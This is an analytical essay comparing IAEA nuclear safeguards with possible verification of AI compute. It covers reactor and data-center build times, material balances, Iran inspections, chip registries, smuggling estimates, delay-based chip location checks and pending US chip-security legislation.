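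Some reactor parts are also hard to buy. The steel vessel that holds the core of the Olkiluoto reactor in Finland weighs 425 tons, according to *Stand und Perspektiven der Atomindustrie* (Schneider, 2025). Manufacturers forge the main sections of such a vessel from enormous single ingots to reduce the number of welds. Only a few companies in the world have presses big enough for the largest pieces, so reactor builders have to order them years ahead.

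Most of the remaining work happens on the construction site. A University of Cambridge paper, *Opportunities and Challenges of Nuclear-powered AI Data Centers* (2026), estimates that a gigawatt of large reactors needs 40,000 person-years of skilled site labor. A site may have 10,000 workers or more, who get in one another's way and lack the tools they would have in a factory. They also learn slowly from one project to the next, because designs and suppliers keep changing and the gaps between projects are long enough for people to forget what they learned. Labor costs in the nuclear industry fall by less than 5 percent each time total output doubles, compared with 15 to 20 percent in other industries.

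Slow construction makes a reactor harder to finance, and a shortage of money slows construction further. The Cambridge paper puts the cost of a large Western reactor at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. If a company borrows $12 billion in equal yearly amounts over ten years at 7 percent, it owes about $4.6 billion in interest before it sells any electricity. If it borrowed the same total over five years, it would owe about $1.8 billion in interest.

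China's record suggests that better organization can remove many of these delays. According to the EIA, China builds reactors in batches of six to ten, standardizes design, licensing and construction, and increasingly makes the main components at home. Bureaucracy and management cause the delays, according to the analysis in ENR. That plausibly explains much of the gap between China and Europe, but not the five years that even the fastest builders need.

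### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) reported that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power, though some of those times were forecasts. Epoch AI now says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Starting operation is an easier milestone than reaching 1 gigawatt, because a site can start operating when only one building is ready.

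Epoch AI measures a data center's construction time from when it sees land clearing or construction, or finds evidence in local permits. Construction time for reactors is measured from a later stage, when the first concrete is poured. Measuring both from the first visible work would make the difference in construction time larger.

The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, and it proved optimistic. Epoch AI had expected the site to pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. But a later Epoch AI table lists only about 560,000 H100e there in early April, which would need less than 500 megawatts of IT power at roughly 850 watts each. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100e by July in the same table, so reaching a gigawatt probably took 13 to 16 months.

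The first Colossus was built faster, although it was much smaller. xAI says it built the site in 122 days, about a fifteenth of the time China needed for Zhangzhou 1. But the company started with an empty factory, so the 122 days do not include constructing the building. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and twice as many by the following February.

Data centers are faster to build than reactors even though they cost more. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but $30 billion of that is for computing hardware, which factories make elsewhere while builders work on the site. Most of a reactor's cost is site labor and overheads, according to the Cambridge paper. A data center also needs no nuclear license, and it can start earning money one building at a time, while a reactor produces nothing to sell until the whole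 unit works.

### New chips in the same building

A data center's electricity, cooling and network connections do not depend on a particular model of chip, so the owner can replace a rack of old servers with newer ones. If the new rack needs no more power or cooling than the old one, nothing outside the building has to change.

New chips become available quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell chips largely displaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales. By then, one Blackwell model, the B300, made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling.

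The gain from better chips also appears in data on the largest sites. Since 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year in compute and 2.3 times in power, so compute per watt has risen about 43 percent a year. At that rate, an owner who replaced every chip with a model two years newer could double a site's compute without using more power. A satellite analyst who estimated the site's power from its cooling fans would get the same estimate before and after the upgrade.

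Newer racks, however, often use more power in the same space and need liquid cooling, so an older building may need new pipes or have to leave some floor space empty. New hardware is also expensive, and old chips remain useful for years. Owners have good reasons not to refit a whole site often, but a state trying to evade a limit might do so anyway.

### How quickly a register goes out of date

If a stock grows at a steady rate, the error in an old declaration depends only on its age and the doubling time:

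True stock ÷ declared stock = 2^(age of declaration ÷ doubling time)

If compute doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. A declaration that was correct a year ago would now cover about 30 percent of the compute.

The calculation assumes that the declaration was complete on its date, that nobody has updated it, that growth has been smooth, and that the doubling time fits the stock being estimated. The seven-month figure for the largest site cannot alone be used to estimate growth in the world total, because companies could build a few huge data centers while the rest of the industry grew slowly.

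Total compute has grown at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If a country kept pace with the world, a year-old declaration of its total compute would therefore be too low by about the same factor.

This total counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some that are not yet running, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. It also includes chips that owners have since retired. Those retired chips matter little while the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, because at that rate about 91 percent of it is less than two years old.

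Reactor capacity grows far more slowly. On July 17, 2026, the IAEA listed 77 reactors under construction, totaling 80.7 gigawatts. Roughly half of that capacity was in China, where construction takes about six years, compared with a world average of about nine, so seven years is a reasonable estimate of the typical build time. If builders start and finish reactors at a steady rate, they complete about a seventh of the total each year, or 11.5 gigawatts. That would add about 2.9 percent a year to the world's fleet, which had a capacity of 400 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

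Other reasonable assumptions give similar answers. The fleet would grow by 2.1 percent a year if every project took 114 months, the average from 2024, and by 4 percent if every project were as fast as Zhangzhou 1. In its *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), the World Nuclear Association expects 54 gigawatts of the capacity now under construction to come online by 2030, which is also about 3 percent a year if that means the end of 2030. These figures ignore closures and assume that the six apparently stalled projects on the IAEA's list go ahead. Actual growth has been slower, with capacity rising by 6 gigawatts in 2024 and only 2 in 2025.

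| Age of declaration | Growth in reactor capacity at 3% a year | Growth in AI compute, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 10% |
| 3 months | 0.7% | 35% |
| 6 months | 1.5% | 81% |
| 12 months | 3% | 228% |

If records aren't updated, a total for the world's AI compute will be off by 10 percent in about a month, while a total for reactors will take more than three years to be off by that much. The world's AI compute would grow by about 30 percent during a delay as long as the one before the new Kursk reactor appeared in PRIS, the IAEA's reactor database.

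Individual data centers grow in jumps rather than along the smooth curve. According to the Epoch AI table, Meta's Prometheus site went from 92,000 H100e in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026. If the site had declared its compute in mid-October, that figure could have left out more than three quarters of its compute just before the next quarterly declaration was due. The record for the largest site, however, may stand for a while. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A reactor's capacity barely changes once it is running, so its entry in a register can stay accurate for decades.

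The growth rate for AI could also change. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, so the seven-month doubling time is shorter than the earlier trend. If the doubling time rose to a year, a year-old declaration would still be too low by a factor of two.

### How delays at AI sites help observers

A new AI data center may wait a long time for electricity. The Cambridge paper describes grid connections as very slow and says that many AI data centers use gas turbines because local grid power is unavailable. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that the first Colossus relied on mobile generators for this reason. Large turbines can have long waiting lists too, and the Cambridge paper quotes a Washington Post warning that labor shortages are also hindering plans to supply AI with power.

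These problems affect construction schedules. Epoch AI first expected Stargate Abilene, in Texas, to pass 1 gigawatt in July 2026, but its later table put the site's next big expansion in November. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, was on Epoch AI's timeline by December 2024, and its first phase is not due to operate until January 2028, so anyone watching it has about three years to decide how to respond. The substations and turbines that cause the delays are also some of the easiest equipment to see, because they are large and outdoors.

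A verifier could therefore expect at least a year's warning of a gigawatt site on empty land, but much less if the site already has a building and a power connection. CoreWeave's data center in Denton, Texas, occupies a former Bitcoin-mining site. Epoch AI's table shows it growing from 7,800 H100e in May 2025 to 130,000 the following February. In clear weather, free satellite images are available about every three days, which would have provided about 40 during the 122 days of the first Colossus project. Most of the early images would have shown an old factory with some new equipment beside it. Even if an analyst had understood them at once, governments would have had only a few months to agree on a response.

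### Small reactors

Factory-built reactors could make nuclear construction more like data center construction. Small modular reactors usually have a capacity below about 500 megawatts, and many are designed to be built in factories as large pieces and assembled on site. The Cambridge paper estimates that up to 60 percent of the work now done on site could move to factories. Satellites would then have less construction to observe and less time to observe it. There would also be more sites or units to monitor. For example, NuScale's modules produce 77 megawatts each, so matching one 1,000-megawatt reactor would take 13 modules.

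So far, small reactors have not been quick to build. China began work on Linglong-1, a reactor of about 100 megawatts, in July 2021, and in June 2026 the EIA still listed it as expected to start in the first half of that year. China takes about as long to build a reactor ten times the size. According to Schneider, Argentina abandoned its small CAREM reactor after ten years of construction, and the few small modular reactors in operation have produced far less electricity than their capacity would allow. The first units of a new design are usually slow to build, though, and no manufacturer has yet had the long run of identical orders that is supposed to speed up construction. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that nearly all the reactors now under construction are large.

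Very small reactors may be faster to build. In May 2025, President Trump ordered faster reactor testing, and the Cambridge paper reports that four microreactor designs met the target of a first chain reaction by July 4, 2026. These were experiments, and the next stage, prototype power units, is due in 2028. A chain reaction at very low power produces little heat for satellites to detect.

Some of the new designs would matter to inspectors because of their fuel as well as their size. According to the Cambridge paper, many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, which would take much less work to enrich to weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel.

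A state that wants plutonium does not need to wait for any of these designs, and it can skip much of what makes a power station slow to build. The United States built Hanford's B Reactor, which made plutonium for its first bombs, in about a year in 1943 and 1944. It had no turbines, no containment building and no civil licensing process. Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar in secret and with foreign help, but it was still not running about six years after construction began. Even so, a verifier should not assume that the five-year minimum for a large civil power station applies to every reactor.

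### Misuse of what already exists

Long construction times do not stop a state from misusing material it already has. At the end of 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors who had been monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon. The rods had come out of the older reactor in 1994 and contained an estimated 20 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for about three bombs. By October 2003, North Korea said it had finished reprocessing them. It already had the reprocessing plant, so it did not have to build anything large that satellites could have detected years in advance. The IAEA therefore bases the timing of its inspections on how quickly a state could convert its material, not on how long a reactor takes to build.

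Developers can repurpose existing chips even faster. A developer that has agreed to use a data center only for inference could begin a forbidden training run the same day.

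## Accounting for nuclear material and for AI chips

North Korea could reprocess its fuel rods within a year because it already had the rods. IAEA inspectors therefore try to know at all times how much nuclear material a state has and where it is. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. The IAEA says its inspectors made more than 3,000 checks in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

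The agency's regular safeguards budget was roughly €160 million a year in the mid-2020s, plus voluntary contributions. That is a little over €50,000 for each check, including laboratories and headquarters staff. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $44 billion, more than 200 times as much as a year of safeguards.

### How safeguards work

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material. It first declares that material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors then visit to check the declaration.

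For each new plant, the state also sends the IAEA a description of the design. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings, looking for things like pipes that the drawings omit, and they return later because operators alter their equipment. Under the original rule, states had to send the design only about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the agency introduced a stricter version, under which states must send the first information as soon as they decide to build.

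Once the plant is running, the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss of material, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA, normally by the end of the following month. About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory. Inspectors compare the records and reports with each other and then with the material. They count containers, read their labels and weigh some of them. They use instruments that measure gamma rays and neutrons to determine how enriched a sample of uranium is, or how much plutonium a can contains, without opening the container. Spent fuel makes the water around it glow faintly blue, so an inspector with a suitable viewer can distinguish a real assembly from a dummy. For the most accurate results, inspectors send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna.

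Inspectors can't stay at every plant, so they leave seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings photograph places such as spent fuel pools often enough to catch anyone moving a heavy shipping cask, which takes hours. If a seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure again.

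Environmental samples can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for uranium or plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium and how far. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three undeclared locations in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found particles of man-made uranium at each.

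The IAEA also sets deadlines, called timeliness goals, for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium (IAEA 2025) and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency inspects less often in states where it has found no sign of a secret program. According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA 2019), it had by then designed individual safeguards approaches for 130 states, which held 97 percent of the material under safeguards.

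### Counting assemblies and measuring solutions

Inspectors compare a plant's books with its contents by calculating a material balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an ordinary power reactor, accounting for nuclear material is mostly counting. Fuel arrives and leaves in the same sealed assemblies, each with a serial number. If a storage pool starts the year with 400 spent assemblies, receives 60 from the core and ships none, it should hold 460. If inspectors count 459, one assembly is missing, and measurement error cannot explain it. An assembly contains three or four kilograms of plutonium when it leaves the core, so two or three assemblies contain a significant quantity.

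Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel, the plutonium is a liquid in tanks and pipes, and later a powder. Some of it sticks to the equipment or goes out with the waste. Every measurement of volume, weight and concentration has an error, so the balance is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has stolen anything.

Measurement error can be larger than the amount of material inspectors are looking for. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed for about that capacity, and 1 percent is the accuracy that the IAEA's safeguards glossary expects of a reprocessing plant. If 80 kg is the standard error, a loss of 80 kg would often pass as ordinary noise. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false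 alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

More frequent balances help. In a month the same plant handles 667 kg, so the error is about 6.7 kg and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is about 22 kg. But an operator who took 5 kg every month would stay below that level and have 60 kg after a year. Adding up the monthly results does not fully solve the problem, because some errors repeat. A scale that reads slightly high in January will probably still do so in June.

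This difficulty arose at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over about 25 years than expected from its records, a gap of about 3 percent. The operator later attributed most of the gap to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed, but 59 kg remained unexplained, or about seven significant quantities. No evidence of theft has emerged. Because such gaps can occur at large plants, the IAEA also installs its own instruments along the pipes, adds cameras and, in some cases, keeps inspectors on site whenever the plant runs.

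Nuclear material is easiest to account for in the part of the civil nuclear industry that is also easiest to see from outside. At plants that handle plutonium in bulk, accounting for the material is difficult even when inspectors have full access.

### What inspectors caught and what they missed

Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq prepared for one. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded research reactor fuel. Inspectors were visiting about every six months, which might have given Iraq enough time between visits, but the bombing that began in January 1991 ended the project. Inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

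Safeguards probably explain part of this record. Another explanation is that it was easier for a state to build a plant the inspectors didn't know about. Four states tried this, and the inspectors missed it.

| State | What inspectors missed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Several enrichment projects in the 1980s | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave inspectors wide access |
| Iran | The Natanz enrichment plant and earlier experiments | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 |
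| Libya | Secret purchases of centrifuges | Western intelligence on the suppliers, and the seizure of a cargo in 2003 |
| Syria | The reactor at Al Kibar | American and Israeli intelligence, before the 2007 bombing |

The IAEA was not the first to discover any of these programs. Baker notes that all of them were exposed or abandoned before they produced a weapon, but the safeguards system contributed little to that outcome.

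North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors caught its false declaration within months of starting work. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites. It later expelled them, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

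Iraq's secret nuclear work embarrassed the IAEA because some of it took place at a site that inspectors knew well. They had visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center regularly, but they went to the buildings that held declared material and had little basis for asking to see the others. Iraq was also enriching uranium with large electromagnets called calutrons, which most experts considered obsolete. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons out of a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

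The agency had always had a right to request "special inspections" at undeclared places, as its board confirmed in 1992. But requesting one amounts to an accusation, and the agency has almost never done so. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which makes wider access more routine.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. Its declarations must also cover uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research on the fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit these places and take environmental samples at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already on the site. The extra information makes it harder for a state to keep a secret program consistent with its declarations. For example, an undeclared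 enrichment plant needs uranium from a mine and rotors from a workshop, and inspectors can ask about both.

More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force. Baker reports no known major failure in states that have accepted one alongside comprehensive safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because a state planning a secret program has good reason not to accept the protocol, and undetected failures can't be counted. Syria never brought one into force. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily for two periods but never ratified it.

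Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to go. Baker says they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own more limited information. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad in 2018, before inspectors took samples there.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had good accounts of Iran's enriched uranium before they lost access to it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

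The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume. According to the IAEA (2025), by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, but not to the damaged ones. The agency's board then passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. Iran, however, had not taken any steps to carry out the agreement.

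Inspections stopped again after the United States and Israel launched new attacks on February 28, 2026. In June and September the agency inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on uranium from Russia. Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only Bushehr in the latest quarter. Inspectors can therefore still enter only a large power reactor, which is also the only type of facility that outsiders can follow reasonably well by satellite.

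The agency has a good figure for the opening stock in Iran's material balance, but nothing after that. It cannot say how much of the uranium the bombs destroyed or buried, or how much Iran moved. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but they can't show what the vehicles carried. In January 2026, the agency told Iran that without access it would be unable to conclude that no material had been diverted.

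The agency lost some of its access earlier, in February 2021. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information that month. It has also refused access since then to the workshops where it makes and tests centrifuges, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

The effect of that last decision became clear on June 12, 2025, the day before the war, when Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but never got there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran's declaration therefore gives inspectors almost nothing to check.

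Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program, and asked the IAEA to protect its confidential information. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's refusal stonewalling, and say no technical obstacle prevents a visit. The owner of a large AI data center might share Iran's concern that inspection data could help someone choose targets.

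### Which inputs to AI can inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, both are scarce, and their radiation makes them unusually easy to detect. An AI model needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled staff. Baker and colleagues compare how compute and the other inputs could be accounted for, and design their verification scheme around large-scale compute.

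| Item | Can an inspector count it? | Can the owner copy it? | How easily does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or enriched uranium | Yes, or measure it, with some error | No | Easily in small amounts, though radiation may reveal it |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | No, only a few factories can make them | By truck or airplane |
| Training data | Only as files, with no fixed total | Yes, at almost no cost | Over a network |
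| Algorithms | No | Yes, and people can remember them | In a file, a paper or a conversation |
| Skilled staff | Roughly | No, though others can learn the work | By changing jobs or traveling |

Nobody can draw up a material balance for data or algorithms, because someone who gives away a copy still has the original. Staff are easier to count, and employees may tell a verifier what they have seen, but ten researchers can be more productive than a hundred others, and none of them has to report which project they work on after hours. Chips are the only input on the list that behaves much like nuclear material, because a company that sells a chip no longer has it.

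### A material balance for chips

A country's chip balance would use the same equation as a nuclear one, with domestic production and imports as receipts, and exports and scrapped chips as shipments. Chips stay in one piece and inspectors can count them, so the balance would resemble that of a power reactor more than that of a reprocessing plant. Each advanced AI chip also has its own identifier. Many have a secret key in the silicon, so an inspector can send the chip a message and check its signed reply, which is more reliable than reading the number on a label.

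AI chips come from few producers. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, three companies supply most of the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. A verifier who could count chips as they left a few factories could estimate total production well. But a manufacturer does not always know where its chips end up. In 2024 evidence emerged that TSMC, filling orders from another Chinese company, had unwittingly made chips that went into Huawei's AI processors.

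Checking a declared stock would take surprisingly little work. If inspectors pick items at random, the chance that they overlook a loss is approximately:

Chance of missing the loss ≈ (1 − share of items checked)^(number of missing items)

Suppose two fuel assemblies are missing from a pool that should hold 1,000. Inspectors would have to check 684 of the listed assemblies to have a 90 percent chance of noticing. If 1,000 chips were missing from a data center that should hold 100,000, a random check of only 230 would give the same chance. The chip sample can be smaller because a violator needs many chips, whereas a couple of fuel assemblies are enough for a bomb.

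The number of chips that would be significant depends on the rule. For a limit on training compute, a verifier could rearrange the European Commission's hardware formula to find how many chips a run needs. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 32,000 H100e to finish in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, or about 8,000 to finish in a year. Fewer chips are needed as chips get faster, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to revise its threshold repeatedly, whereas the IAEA has used the same threshold for plutonium, 8 kg, for decades.

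Several features make chips hard to track. They emit no radiation, so border inspectors have no equivalent of a radiation detector to find them. They are also easy to transport. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so a thousand chips in these servers weigh about 16 tonnes, roughly one truckload.

Chips also break, which creates a small version of the reprocessing plant's problem. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips. If each interruption had meant replacing a chip, Meta would have replaced about 6 percent of its chips a year, which is equivalent to 6,000 at a site with 100,000. An operator could hide thousands of working chips by reporting them as scrap, unless inspectors saw the broken ones or witnessed their destruction.

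Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, counting inspectors' budgets and interruptions to the plants. The estimate assumes that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to get around the rules.

### The chips that already exist

The largest gap in a chip balance would be the opening stock. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that more than 15 million H100e of compute had been sold worldwide. At the estimated growth rate of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, that total would reach roughly 40 million to 60 million a year later. No government or international body has a register of those chips. Even 40 million H100e would be enough for more than a thousand simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations, though most of the chips are in commercial data centers and in use for other work.

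Unregistered chips would become less important over time, unlike unregistered plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. If states began registering every new chip today and total compute kept growing at its recent rate, the older, unregistered chips would provide only about 9 percent of total compute after two years. They would also be slower than the new chips and nearer to the end of their working lives. If growth slowed sharply, they would remain important for longer. In either case, the old stock would still be large in absolute terms, so a verifier would want to find and register as much of it as possible.

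### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls give some idea of how hard it is to track chips after a sale. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules, usually through shell companies in countries the controls do not cover. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes two cases reported in the press. In one, a vendor in Shenzhen was arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million. In the other, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

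Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have considerably more compute than Huawei's data center at Horinger. *Tracking AI Chips*, a more recent study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the diversion indisputable but says its exact volume remains unknown.

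The estimate of smuggled chips has a tenfold or larger range of uncertainty, compared with a 1 percent error at a reprocessing plant. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has yet tried to run a proper balance for chips, and the estimate has to rely on sources such as court cases, customs data and online advertisements. It also counts chips that were smuggled in breach of American law, which would not necessarily violate a treaty. Their Chinese owners know where they are, and an agreement could ask China to declare them. China might hesitate, since the declaration would help American prosecutors identify the smugglers.

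### Checking where a chip is

Several groups have proposed that chips help prove their own location. GPS is a poor choice because its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, favors measuring delay instead. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip.

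Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after one millisecond must therefore come from a chip within 150 km:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the signal's round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. The method can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't locate a chip that is somewhere else. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use another machine in Singapore to answer in its place.

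The CSET study finds that this approach, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust available option. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial." It also argues that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and that it is useful mainly for producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That would amount to a chip registry, which IAPS also suggests.

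Critics doubt that tracking could work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it would need vast infrastructure and a level of international cooperation that does not exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to that association, but Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

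Better evidence comes from Nvidia, which announced on November 30, 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorized place, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Tracking is therefore no longer untested, but the software probably covers less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, and it covers customers who have agreed to run it, not smugglers trying to avoid it.

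Regulators have simpler options in the meantime. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and others, lists checks that regulators could introduce in about a year.

### Chip security bills in Congress

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The draft that Newsroom America described in November 2026 would accept inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. These differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement is only a declaration, which a smuggler's shell company could sign.

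By then the act was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching three export control bills to the defense bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

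These measures would give the United States much better records of where American chips go, but they would not produce an international account. They would not cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, or chips that American companies keep in the United States. A treaty between the United States and China would need figures for both groups of chips, and China is unlikely to accept a count that depends on American software and servers.

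Location also matters less for a chip than for a kilogram of plutonium, because people can use a chip remotely from another country. The US government has begun to respond to this. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes as closing a loophole. Nvidia says it will apply the department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. Without such rules, a chip could stay in a Malaysian data center and pass every location check while a customer in Beijing used it all year to train a model.

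## What a facility's capacity says about its use

A verifier who has counted the chips in a data center can calculate the most computing those chips could have done, wherever the customers are. Nuclear analysts can similarly calculate the most plutonium a reactor could have made, and they learn more of what they need to know from the result.

### The most plutonium a reactor can make

The neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium come from fission, which also makes the heat, so the heat a reactor has produced limits how much plutonium it can have made. One megawatt-day, meaning a megawatt of heat for a day, takes about 2.7 × 10^21 fissions. Each fission of uranium-235 releases 2.4 neutrons on average. One of them has to cause the next fission, and others escape from the core or end up in the coolant and other materials. In a reactor fueled with natural uranium, roughly 0.85 neutrons per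 fission go into making plutonium, which works out at about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day:

Plutonium made ≈ 0.9 grams × megawatts of heat × days at that power

A 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of the one Syria built at Al Kibar, would make 6.75 kg of plutonium in 300 days at full power, or 8.2 kg if it ran all year. Both amounts are close to the significant quantity of 8 kg. An analyst who knows the reactor's size therefore knows that it can make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, even without knowing its power on any particular day.

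The figure of 0.9 grams applies only at low burn-up, when operators remove the fuel before it has produced much heat. In fuel that stays in longer, some of the plutonium also undergoes fission. Fuel stays in large power reactors for years, so the formula overstates their plutonium output. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and runs 90 percent of the time, the formula gives nearly 890 kg a year, about four times what such a reactor discharges.

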